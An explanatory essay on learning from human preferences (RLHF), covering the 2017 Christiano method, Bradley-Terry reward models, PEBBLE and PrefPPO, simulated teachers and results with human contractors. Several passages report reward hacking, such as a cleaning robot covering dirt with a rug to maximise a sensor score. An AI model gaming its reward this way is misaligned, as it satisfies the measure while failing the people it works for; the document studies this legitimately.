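# Learning from human preferences (RLHF) as the baseline for teaching agents what non-expert users want

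## What problem does learning from preferences solve, and for whom?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for teaching a machine an objective by asking people to judge its behaviour. Most later work builds on the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. In that version, a person watches pairs of short clips of the machine at work and picks the better clip in each pair. A program fits a scoring rule to these comparisons as they come in, and the machine practises until it scores well by that rule. Nobody has to write the rule down, and the researchers hoped that people with no technical training could set a machine's goals this way.

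Take a robot that clears the table after dinner. The robot is the *agent*: something that observes its situation and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses, leading from what the camera picks up (a plate with food on it) to what the arm does next (scrape, then lift). A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each thing the agent does in each situation, say +1 when a plate reaches the dishwasher and −5 when one breaks. *Reinforcement learning* is trial and error with those numbers: the agent acts, collects its rewards, and shifts its policy towards whatever made the total larger. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the total in its usual form, which comes to

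J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for an average, since the same policy can turn out differently on different evenings. Whatever the robot's owner wants has to get in through the r's. The formula has no other place for it.

### Why written rewards go wrong

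A computer has to calculate the reward for cleaning a table from the robot's sensors, as Christiano and colleagues point out. "The table is clear" therefore becomes something like "no objects appear in the camera's view of the tabletop", and a robot that sweeps the crockery onto the floor earns the full reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that covers up the dirt, because dirt the camera can't detect counts as removed.

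Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated almost exactly that case. The room has 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor's reward counts the cells that do not look dirty, so covering dirt earns as much as removing it. After 500 practice episodes, the robot ended with a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24, but it had delivered no dirt to the bin. It would have scored 20 by standing still. The experiment shows that an agent needs little pushing to fall into such a trap, but Osei set this one on purpose, so we can't infer from it how often such traps occur in ordinary work.

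To fix this, Osei added a penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying it at the end, and mixed in recordings of genuine cleaning. The retrained robot stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four patches. But someone has to know the tricks in advance to write that penalty, and the owner of a cleaning robot usually won't.

Professional help reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined reward functions from Eureka and URDP, two systems that use a language model to write the reward, on 20 tasks for a robot hand. Agents could exploit 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's, collecting high reward while failing the task. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 accounts of learning systems surprising their makers. Many involve this kind of exploitation, and they conclude that today's large pretrained models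 have not solved the problem and can make it worse.

Wirth and colleagues list three further difficulties, which are probably more common. First, a reward has to guide the learner as well as define the goal, and these two purposes can conflict. Second, some events should never happen, but a reward of minus infinity breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary large penalty. Third, most tasks have several aims, and the designer has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. Hardly anyone can say how many seconds saved are worth one chipped glass, but plenty of people could watch two robots attempt the task and say which they would rather have in the kitchen.

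### Which non-experts?

"Non-expert" describes people with very different difficulties. A waiter with twenty years of experience knows exactly how to clear a table and could demonstrate it, but has no training in machine learning and cannot write a reward function.

Zhang and colleagues compare human guidance to the work of a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give feedback that helps the athlete. Even engineers often cannot demonstrate a behavior for a robot, because the robot may have joints and limbs that no human body has.

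Other users know little about the domain itself. Most people, for example, would have to guess which of two dosing schedules was working better for a patient with a tumour.

People who teach an agent by comparing its behaviours do not need to program or to perform the task themselves, but they do need to know which behaviour is better, because the agent learns from their judgements. So when a study reports success with "non-experts", it matters whether they lacked programming skill or an understanding of the task, since results from the first group carry over poorly to the second.

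### Older ways of teaching

Writing a reward function is the most demanding way for a user to teach an agent. The user must express the goal as a formula over sensor readings, put numbers on the trade-offs, and anticipate loopholes, then train the agent, see what went wrong, and start again. The advantage is that a program can use very little computation to apply the formula to each of the millions of steps an agent takes during training, which is far more than a human teacher could judge.

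The user can also demonstrate the task instead of writing a formula, either by doing it or by steering the robot through it, and the agent learns from the recording. The agent can copy the actions directly (behavioural cloning) or look for a reward function under which the recorded actions come out best and then train on that (inverse reinforcement learning). Demonstrating takes no mathematics, but it does take skill and often a lot of time. According to Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, adapting a general-purpose robot model to one new task usually takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations, mostly by remote control, which puts the approach out of reach for everyday users. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that the agent struggles to outdo its demonstrator, that more than one reward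 function can usually explain the same recordings, and that people often demonstrate something other than what they want the machine to do. This last problem affects even a user with perfect skill, since someone who drives fast may well want a car that drives slowly.

People can train an agent by scoring its behavior as it acts, without writing code or performing the task themselves. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), in which the trainer watches the agent live and presses one key for good behavior and another for bad. The agent fits a model Ĥ(s, a) to predict the score for action a in situation s, then takes the action with the highest predicted score. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, it doesn't add up future rewards, because the trainer is assumed to have considered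 each action's long-term effects when scoring it.

Nine people trained agents to play the puzzle game Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. In each group, at least a quarter could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines, compared with 5 for the next-best algorithm that learned without a human trainer. Other algorithms eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. The four car trainers without a computer-science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better. Four people is a small sample, but this is direct evidence that people without technical training can teach an agent.

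Knox and Stone's TAMER experiment is weaker evidence about people who cannot perform the task, because the instructions sent to AI students had them first drive the car until they knew what a nearly perfect run looked like. TAMER also needs a trainer who stays alert and presses promptly. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to score single actions, so the program spread each key press over the actions the car had taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. Knox and Stone also suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, in which case the meaning of a key press would change during a session. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that some trainers mainly reward good actions while others mainly punish bad ones.

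### From ranking whole runs to comparing clips

Comparisons avoid part of this trouble because the person needs no fixed scale. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, turned to comparisons because of a problem in swarm robotics, where many small robots produce a joint result. An engineer can see whether the swarm is doing well but usually does not know what each robot should do and, as they observe, can hardly impersonate one. In their method, the robot shows a behaviour, the engineer ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot updates its estimate of the engineer's preferences and uses it to generate the next behaviour. They wanted this to work within a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings.

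A year later Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, tried to make each ranking count for more. They describe a run by a list u of numbers, the share of time the robot spent in each kind of sensor-and-motor state, and score it as a weighted sum w·u with unknown weights w. Every ranking rules out some weights. If the engineer prefers run A to run B, only those w survive for which w·u_A exceeds w·u_B. The program then looks for a new run that makes

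E[ max(w·u_new, w·u_best) ]

large, where the average goes over the surviving weights and u_best is the favourite so far. Such a run has a real chance of becoming the new favourite, and the answer is informative either way. In two simulated tasks, the car in the valley and a course of cancer treatment, the method caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after 15 rounds. Inverse reinforcement learning itself had needed about seven rounds for the car and two for the treatment, but it began with an expert's demonstration, which is just what some users cannot supply.

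The same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli objected in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* that it is too much to expect a judge to rank whole runs, because the judge has to know how well a policy will do overall. They instead showed the judge pairs of short snippets that started from the same situation and asked which was closer to the behaviour the judge had in mind. In one task, each snippet was a few seconds of bicycle riding.

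Both 2012 experiments simulated the preferences instead of asking people. Akrour and colleagues computed them from a formula, for reproducibility, and Wilson and colleagues programmed an automated expert that had access to the target policy. Both papers call the judge an "expert", meaning someone who can tell good behaviour from bad, but by 2017 a person in nearly the same role was called a "non-expert".

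### The four aims of 2017, and what a baseline is

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for problems without a well-specified reward function. They wanted it to handle tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour even if they can't demonstrate it. It should also let non-expert users teach agents, scale to large problems, and need little feedback from the user.

The last two aims conflict. An agent learning a video game may need thousands of hours of play, and no one will give feedback for that long. The fitted reward function therefore replaced human feedback during most of the practice, so people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Using short clips also reduced the time each comparison took. Compared with the earlier work of Akrour and colleagues, the 2017 experiments used roughly a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time.

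The non-experts were mostly contractors who had no technical training and didn't know the simulated environments or the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. This was a domain where judging took little study, since it is easy to see that a simulated robot has fallen over. The contractors also judged clips against a goal someone else had set, such as getting the robot to move further, whereas a person teaching a robot at home has to work out what they want.

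In an experiment, a baseline is the method a researcher compares a new one against. If a table-clearing robot gets 80% of the plates into the dishwasher, that is a good result if the usual way of training gets 40%, but a poor one if it gets 95%. Knox and Stone compared cars trained by people with two versions of Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns from the true reward. On average, the human-trained cars stayed ahead of the version tuned to do well after three episodes. They led the version tuned for twenty episodes for the first five and were then about level with it. Christiano and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward as their baseline, and said they hoped to come close to it, not to beat it.

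Their method has since become a standard baseline. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers often cite the 2017 paper as the seminal reference for RLHF, although the paper used an older name, preference-based reinforcement learning. Bıyık calls learning from preferences the standard technique for aligning large pretrained models with what people want. Researchers compare new methods against it partly because it is well known and partly because it is convenient. It needs only clips and a choice between them, not a hand-made list of features for each new task, so researchers can easily reuse it across experiments. Where the true reward is known, a program can answer the questions in a person's place, which lets a researcher test a rival method without recruiting anybody. But these tests are less informative about non-experts, because answers computed from the true reward don't include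 the mistakes people make when they misunderstand the task.

The method also leaves room for improvement. A plain choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and Bıyık warns that comparisons may spare people the work of demonstrating but require so many rounds of questions that everyday users cannot manage them either. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 answers per task for their simulated robots. If every answer were a plain left or right, together they would carry at most 700 bits, about as much as 88 typed characters.

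## How does the standard method turn comparisons into behaviour?

Christiano and colleagues use two neural networks, a policy and a *reward model*, to train an agent over millions of steps from seven hundred human answers. The reward model, written r̂, stands in for the user's unwritten reward function. It takes in an observation and an action and outputs a number. People's answers are used to train only the reward model, and its output is then used to train the policy.

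### Once round the loop

Suppose the table-clearing robot has just started. Its policy is random and its arm flails. The program records everything, cuts two short clips from the recording and shows them to a person as video. In the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, each clip lasted 1.5 seconds and covered between 15 and 60 of the agent's actions, depending on the task. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and their viewing time grew in proportion to the clip's length only once clips were long enough. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clip beyond that point.

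The two clips usually start from different situations. Wilson and colleagues started both from the same one, but this requires a system that a program can reset at will. The contractors in the 2017 study were instead told to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, and those judging video games were also told not to worry about how the agent had reached that situation.

A contractor could give four answers: left is better, right is better, a tie, or "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tells" and stores each other answer as a pair of weights μ, which is (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip, (0, 1) if they chose the second and (½, ½) for a tie. The instructions for one task, balancing a pendulum, told contractors to expect many ties, because the pendulum would often have fallen over in both clips, and many "can't tells", because it would often be off the screen.

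Next the program refits the reward model, r̂, to the stored answers. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, using r̂ to reward the robot's actions. The robot's behaviour changes a little, which provides new clips to ask about.

### Why the three processes run at once

Christiano and colleagues have the agent practise, question the person and fit the reward model at the same time, rather than in turns. Clips of the agent's practice go to the person, the person's answers go to the fitting program, and the updated reward model goes back to the agent.

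Part of the reason is that people answer much more slowly than the agent acts. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average question. A run of 50 million steps on an Atari video game took about a day, so the agent could take some 1,700 to 2,900 steps in the time a person spent on one pair of clips. If it had to wait for each answer, it would be idle most of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues count it among the defining features of the methods they survey that the agent never has to wait for the person and the person doesn't have to be there the whole time. TAMER's trainers did have to be there throughout.

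The other reason to spread questions over training is that the behaviour worth asking about keeps changing. A flailing robot never gets near the dishwasher, so no early question can be about loading it. If all the questions came at the start, the reward model would learn to judge flailing and little else, and the policy would soon reach behaviour for which r̂ was meaningless. When Christiano and colleagues tried this on the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the same volley repeated endlessly. If the questions had been spread over training, a person would have seen those volleys and could have rated them lower.

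### From an answer to a score

The reward model scores single moments, but the person judged whole clips. To connect the two, the program adds up the predicted rewards over each clip. Call the sums R_A and R_B. The probability that the person prefers clip A is then taken to be

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R_A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A)), so the probability depends only on the gap between the sums. If the sums are equal, the probability is one half. Each extra point of gap multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. A gap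 of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so one point of predicted reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Using a plain sum is a substantial assumption. The sum is the same whether the plate lands in the rack at the beginning of the clip or at the end, and it ignores everything before and after the clip. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, note that most work on learning from preferences has assumed this formula, although some researchers have recently questioned whether it describes people adequately.

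To fit the reward model, the program needs a measure of how badly its predictions missed. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[ μ_A · log P(A over B) + μ_B · log P(B over A) ]

with natural logarithms. The loss is small when the model gave the person's actual answer a high probability, and large when it gave that answer a low one. The program adds up the losses for all the stored comparisons and changes the network's weights so as to bring the total down.

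Take two clips with predicted sums of 2 and 1. The formula gives P(A over B) = 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718) = 0.731. If the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If they pick B, it is −log 0.269 = 1.313. Calculus also gives the direction of the correction. The slope of the loss with respect to R_A is P(A over B) − μ_A, and the slope with respect to R_B is the same number with its sign reversed. Going downhill with a step size of 1, as if the program could adjust the two sums directly, has these effects:

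| The person's answer | Loss | Change in R_A | Change in R_B | New P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.313 | +0.269 | −0.269 | 0.823 |
| B is better | 1.313 | −0.731 | +0.731 | 0.386 |
| Tie | 0.813 | −0.231 | +0.231 | 0.631 |
| Can't tell | none | 0 | 0 | 0.731 |

The lower the probability the model gave an answer, the more that answer changes the scores. Here, a single vote for B is enough to reverse the ranking. A tie also changes the scores, by bringing the two sums closer together. If many people compared this same pair and 73.1% of them chose A, the updates toward A and B would cancel out, leaving the scores unchanged.

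The program can change the scores only by adjusting the network's weights, and because R_A is a plain sum, each answer pushes the score of every moment in a clip equally. The network can still learn which moments mattered from comparisons between different clips. Suppose both clips open with the gripper closing on a plate, but the plate ends up in the rack in clip A and on the floor in clip B. If the person picks A, the answer pushes the closing gripper's score up in clip A and down by the same amount in clip B, so the two pushes cancel. The score for the rack rises and the score for the floor falls. Over hundreds of comparisons between varied clips, the network learns to distinguish the moments that mattered from those that happened to appear alongside them. Because it gives similar scores to similar moments, what it learns about one plate also applies to plates that nobody has judged.

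Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula because people make some errors however obvious the right answer is, and the plain formula doesn't account for that. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × P + 0.05. In the example, 0.731 becomes 0.708, and the two possible losses become 0.345 and 1.231. The difference is slight here but matters when the scores are far apart. If the sums are 10 and 0 and the contractor hits the wrong key, the plain formula gives a loss of 10 and a push on the scores close to the maximum of 1. With the adjustment, the loss is about 3 and the push is below 0.001.

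### Three reward models and the questions they disagree on

Several networks can fit the same few hundred answers and still assign different rewards to behaviour that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues use this by training three reward models. If there are 700 stored comparisons, each network gets its own 700, drawn at random from the store with repeats allowed, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The program rescales each network's outputs separately so that none dominates, then averages them to get r̂.

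With so few answers, a network can easily memorise them and learn nothing general. To guard against this, the program withholds about 37% of the data from each network as a test. It then tunes a penalty on large weights until the loss on the withheld answers is between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the answers used for fitting. A much higher ratio would suggest memorising.

The program also uses the three networks to choose which pairs to show the person. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as the person will see, has each network predict the answer for every pair, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the networks put the probability that clip A wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and at 0.5 each time for another. Whichever way the person answers the first pair, at least one network will have been badly wrong and will have to change. The second pair may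 show two equally good clips, in which case the networks will learn little from the answer.

Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks randomly chosen questions worked better. Ideally, the program would pick the question whose answer would most improve the agent, but that would require predicting, for every candidate pair, how the agent would behave after retraining on each possible answer. This would take far too much computation.

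The rate of questions falls as training goes on. For the simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons (175 out of 700) came from the untrained policy at the very beginning. After that the rate was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. It had halved after two million frames and was down to a tenth after eighteen million. The early questions give the agent a usable reward from the start, since a policy that trains on a meaningless r̂ may pick up habits it never loses. The later ones keep the reward model up to date as the agent reaches new situations. In the Atari experiments, the program also fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 answers, so that a mass of old judgements about clumsy play would not drown out the new ones. With real contractors the schedule was only approximate, because they worked at uneven rates.

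### Training on a reward that keeps changing

The policy is trained on r̂ as it would be on any other reward function, except that r̂ changes from time to time. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from what the current policy has just done and then discard that experience, so outdated rewards are not reused. They used A2C for the Atari games and TRPO for the robots. They also increased TRPO's bonus for varied actions, because an agent that keeps repeating one behaviour won't discover when a different one starts to bring more reward.

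The rewards also need rescaling. If two clips are the same length, adding 5 to the reward at every moment raises both sums equally and leaves the predicted answer unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. The size of the rewards is not much more meaningful, because under the Bradley-Terry model it reflects how consistently people answer, and a learning algorithm may require rewards of a different size. The program therefore shifts the rewards to an average of zero and scales them to a fixed standard deviation, which is 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari.

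Kaufmann and colleagues point out a mismatch between how the reward model is trained and how it is used, which rescaling cannot remove. The program trains the model to predict which of two clips a person will choose, then uses it to train an agent. A model that predicts these choices well can still lead to a poor policy, for instance if its few errors fall in situations that the agent learns to seek out.

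### PEBBLE and PrefPPO

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) kept the formula, the loss and the choice between two clips, but changed nearly everything else. They wanted the agent to need fewer answers, and saw two places where the 2017 version wasted them.

The first questions are wasteful because there is so little to see. A person who has to choose between two clips of random twitching can hardly express a preference about clearing tables. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration, 10,000 steps in the original experiments, in which nobody answers anything. The agent earns a reward for novelty instead:

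r_int(s) = log ‖ s − s_k ‖

Here s is the current state (for a robot, a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds), and s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among all the states the agent has visited so far. The agent gets a large reward for reaching a state far from its neighbours, and very little for holding the arm in the same position for the twentieth time. By the time the questions begin, the agent can produce movements that differ enough to be worth comparing.

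The second waste is that on-policy algorithms discard past experience, so the agent needs more practice, and longer practice requires more supervision. Lee and colleagues switched to SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy algorithm, which stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. But each record in the buffer includes a reward calculated by the version of r̂ in use at the time. Suppose an early reward model gave +0.8 for pushing a plate towards the table's edge, because the person had preferred a clip of that to a clip in which nothing happened. After the person sees a plate smash, the new model gives −0.6 for the same move. The old records would still contain +0.8, so the agent would be learning from contradictory rewards.

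PEBBLE's remedy is to relabel the entire buffer with new rewards after every update of the reward model. This takes some computation but no further practice or questions, and it lets one new answer change what the robot learns from all its stored experience. Lee and colleagues credit relabelling with a large part of PEBBLE's advantage. *LEMUR*, a 2026 method for balancing several objectives, performed only modestly worse without relabelling, so the size of the benefit probably depends on the set-up.

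PEBBLE also no longer runs everything at once. The agent practises for a fixed number of steps, then stops while the teacher answers a batch of questions. On one walking task with a budget of 1,400 questions, the teacher answered 140 questions after every 20,000 steps. At the contractors' pace of three to five seconds per question, each batch would take a person 7 to 12 minutes. The batches stay the same size throughout, and later tests with shrinking or growing batches did not improve results much. The reward model is still an ensemble of three networks, but each now ends in a function that keeps its output between −1 and 1.

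By default, PEBBLE also picks questions differently, selecting the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half, a criterion known as entropy. In the example above, it would favour the pair for which all three networks predicted 0.5, which would not be chosen under the disagreement criterion.

To have something to compare PEBBLE with, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 method around PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a newer on-policy algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. They called the result Preference PPO. The same group, joined by Anca Dragan, shortened the name to PrefPPO in a benchmark for such methods, which Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) presented in *B-Pref*. The three versions compare as follows:

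| | 2017 method | PrefPPO | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the first clips | Untrained policy | Untrained policy (in *B-Pref*, an agent that has explored) | An agent that has explored |
| Policy learner | A2C or TRPO | PPO | SAC |
| Old experience | Discarded | Discarded | Kept, with rewards rewritten |
| Choice of pairs | Disagreement | Disagreement | Entropy (in *B-Pref*, mostly disagreement) |
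| Timing of questions | Alongside practice, at a falling rate | In batches of equal size | In batches of equal size |

So the same name can cover different procedures. In the PEBBLE paper, PrefPPO starts without exploration, and adding exploration improved it on two of the three walking and running tasks. In *B-Pref*, every method gets exploration, which makes PrefPPO a stronger baseline. The 10% allowance for random answers also changed. When Lee and colleagues tried it in *B-Pref*, they applied the 0.9 and the 0.05 to the person's answer instead of to the prediction. In that form it no longer limits the loss from a wrong key press, which is still about 9.5 when the sums are 10 and 0.

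### Which version do researchers use now?

PEBBLE is the usual baseline in 2025 and 2026 papers that train simulated robots with questions asked during training. *PRIMT* (2025) uses it as the framework for all the methods it compares. *PB²* (2025) compares a new method with PEBBLE and three of its successors, each of which changes one part. RUNE adds a reward bonus for visiting situations where the reward models disagree, QPA selects questions about behaviour close to that of the current policy, and RIME filters out answers that look like mistakes. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how wrong answers affect PEBBLE and RUNE. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) also uses PEBBLE as the underlying algorithm, but adds a rough hand-written reward for the answers to correct.

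*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers typically build on the standard method. It deals with groups of teachers in which some answer at random or even backwards. Its method multiplies the gap R_A − R_B by a number α for each teacher, which the program learns together with the reward model, and keeps PEBBLE's policy training unchanged. An α near zero gives a teacher's answers little influence, and a negative α reverses them. Setting every α to 1 gives plain Bradley-Terry, so ordinary PEBBLE treats all teachers as equally reliable. On one simulated sweeping task, a single backwards teacher among four was enough to stop ordinary PEBBLE from learning.

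Researchers still use PrefPPO when they prefer on-policy training. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) used it as the baseline for teaching a small drone to fly loops. PrefPPO reached 55.2% of the performance of an agent trained on a hand-written reward, against 88.4% for the paper's own method, which replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with one that accounts for the ensemble's uncertainty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also trains every method with PPO, so that the differences between them come mainly from the reward models and the choice of questions.

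Neither name fits work in which all the answers are collected before training starts. *PrefMoE* (2026), which learns from a fixed set of crowdsourced answers, uses as its baseline a plain network that scores each moment separately, which it describes as the most common kind of reward model in the field. This baseline is the 2017 reward model without the loop of asking for new answers during training. Assmus and colleagues use no reward model and compare their method mainly with others that use none.

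In recent robotics papers, the "standard method" used for comparison is therefore usually PEBBLE, and a program usually answers the questions. This affects the number of questions in the baseline. On its two most demanding manipulation tasks, PEBBLE had budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 questions, all to be answered by a scripted teacher. At three to five seconds each, 50,000 questions would take a person between 42 and 69 hours, whereas the longest of the 2017 experiments with real contractors took five hours. When Lee and colleagues answered the questions themselves, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip or wave a leg, they answered 200 or fewer.

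## How well does it work when real people give the answers?

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robots and seven Atari games. Each task came with a reward function, but the agents that learned from people had no access to it. The researchers used this true reward to score those agents and to train two other groups for comparison. One group learned directly from the true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The other learned from a *simulated teacher*, a program that answers the same questions as a person but always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

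### The 2017 results

With 700 answers from people for each robot task, the agents performed nearly as well as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although their progress was less steady. Depending on the task, a person's answer was between half as useful and just as useful as an answer from the program. With 1,400 answers from the program, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect this is because the fitted reward gives some credit for any behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner.

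On one task, Ant, which used a four-legged robot, people's answers worked much better than the program's. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which helped the agent learn. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The advantage therefore came at least partly from a good instruction.

The Atari games were harder. People answered 5,500 questions per game, and on most games their answers worked about as well as 3,300 to 5,500 answers from the program. With the program's answers, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It reached that level more slowly on Seaquest, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a good deal but never caught up. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people might do slightly worse than the program because they make mistakes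 and because different contractors working on the same agent may disagree. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, so many answers could fall within one narrow stage of the agent's learning.

In the driving game Enduro, the player scores by overtaking other cars. An agent that begins by steering at random hardly ever overtakes one, so it can learn very little from the true reward. The simulated teacher has the same problem, because it rates two clips as equal whenever neither contains any reward. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their preferences beat the one trained on the true reward.

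In Qbert, by contrast, human feedback worked less well than the simulated teacher. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. With the simulated teacher, the agent eventually played nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, but with people it never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. The simulated teacher avoids this problem because it just adds up the points in each clip.

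These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the program's results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. Reinforcement learning results can vary quite a bit between runs, so luck may explain some of the failure on Qbert and some of the success on Enduro.

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, using the simulated teacher in every test. When they asked all the questions at the start of training, the agent ended up in the endless Pong rallies mentioned earlier. The simulated teacher made no mistakes in that test, so better answers would not have prevented the rallies.

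Showing single frames instead of clips also worsened results on the robot tasks, and the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to make up for it. In another test, the program gave the exact total reward for each clip instead of comparing two clips. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, even though a number carries more information than a choice. The likely reason is that the rewards varied so much in size that the network struggled to predict them. On the Atari games, neither exact totals nor comparisons were consistently better.

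### Who gave the answers?

Contractors gave the answers for six of the eight robot tasks and for the Atari games. An author gave the answers for the other two robot tasks, an arm reaching for a target (Reacher) and a running robot (Cheetah), because time was short.

The contractors also had more help than "non-expert" suggests. For the two-legged Walker, their instructions were to prefer the clip where the middle of the robot moved further to the right and, if the two were about equal, the one where it was higher, which is close to a reward function in words. Contractors judging the Atari games had to play each game for five minutes first, and they got a list of good and bad events, such as shooting an enemy ship or being shot by one.

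Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the tasks to suit human judges. They removed a penalty for large joint forces from the robots' original rewards, because nobody can see those forces in a video. This made the test fairer, but a robot's owner may well care about something a video doesn't show, like wear on the motors, and couldn't teach it by comparing clips.

In three further experiments, the researchers taught behaviours for which they had no reward function. They taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, and the Cheetah to run on one leg with 800. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons to teach the car to keep level with other cars, although it had trouble when the background changed. The researchers gave all the answers in these experiments themselves. The 2017 paper therefore shows that people without technical training can apply a rule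 that researchers have spelled out for them. It also shows that researchers can teach an agent something new, but not that non-experts can.

### Why a program usually answers instead

Human answers are cheap when training a single agent. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers take about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Comparing methods takes much more human time because it requires many training runs. *B-Pref* compared two methods on four tasks with six kinds of teacher and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 runs. In its experiments on choosing questions, a four-legged robot had a budget of 2,000 questions per run. At three to five seconds per question, a person would need between 17 and 28 hours to answer the questions for ten runs, which together produce one bar on a chart. If the researcher then changed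 a setting, the person would have to answer a new set of questions.

Nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function, so researchers also can't use it to measure how well the agent has satisfied that person. With a simulated teacher, they can score the agent using the reward function that produced the answers.

Lee and colleagues thought it unrealistic to test methods only on a teacher who is never wrong, so they built simulated teachers with human-like faults. Their program chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the true rewards and with two extra settings. It multiplies each reward by γ once for every step between it and the end of the clip, and it multiplies each clip's total by β, which sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. When the totals are 2 and 1, raising β from 1 to 5 lifts the better clip's chance from 73% to 99%. At β = 0 the teacher is tossing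 a coin, and as β grows without limit it becomes perfect. The faults are as follows:

| Fault | What the program does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable judgement | Picks at random with the formula's probabilities, so it errs mostly on close calls | β = 1 |
| Slips | Swaps the finished answer, however obvious the choice was | 10% of answers |
| Short-sightedness | Gives less weight to what happened early in the clip | γ = 0.9 |
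| Skipped questions | Refuses to answer if neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold | Threshold above zero |
| Ties | Calls a tie if the two totals differ by less than a threshold | Threshold above zero |

With γ = 0.9, an event ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as one at the end, and an event forty steps before hardly counts. Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time, and acknowledge that people's real behavior may not match any single fault.

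Wrong answers did the most damage. Both PEBBLE and PrefPPO often performed poorly when the teacher made mistakes or judged unreliably. Ties and skipped questions were much less harmful, and on the four-legged robot they even led to better results than perfect answers did. A plausible reason is that a perfect teacher picks the clip with slightly more reward even when both show the robot lying on its back, perhaps because a leg twitched in the right direction. Calling such clips a tie gives the reward model more useful training data.

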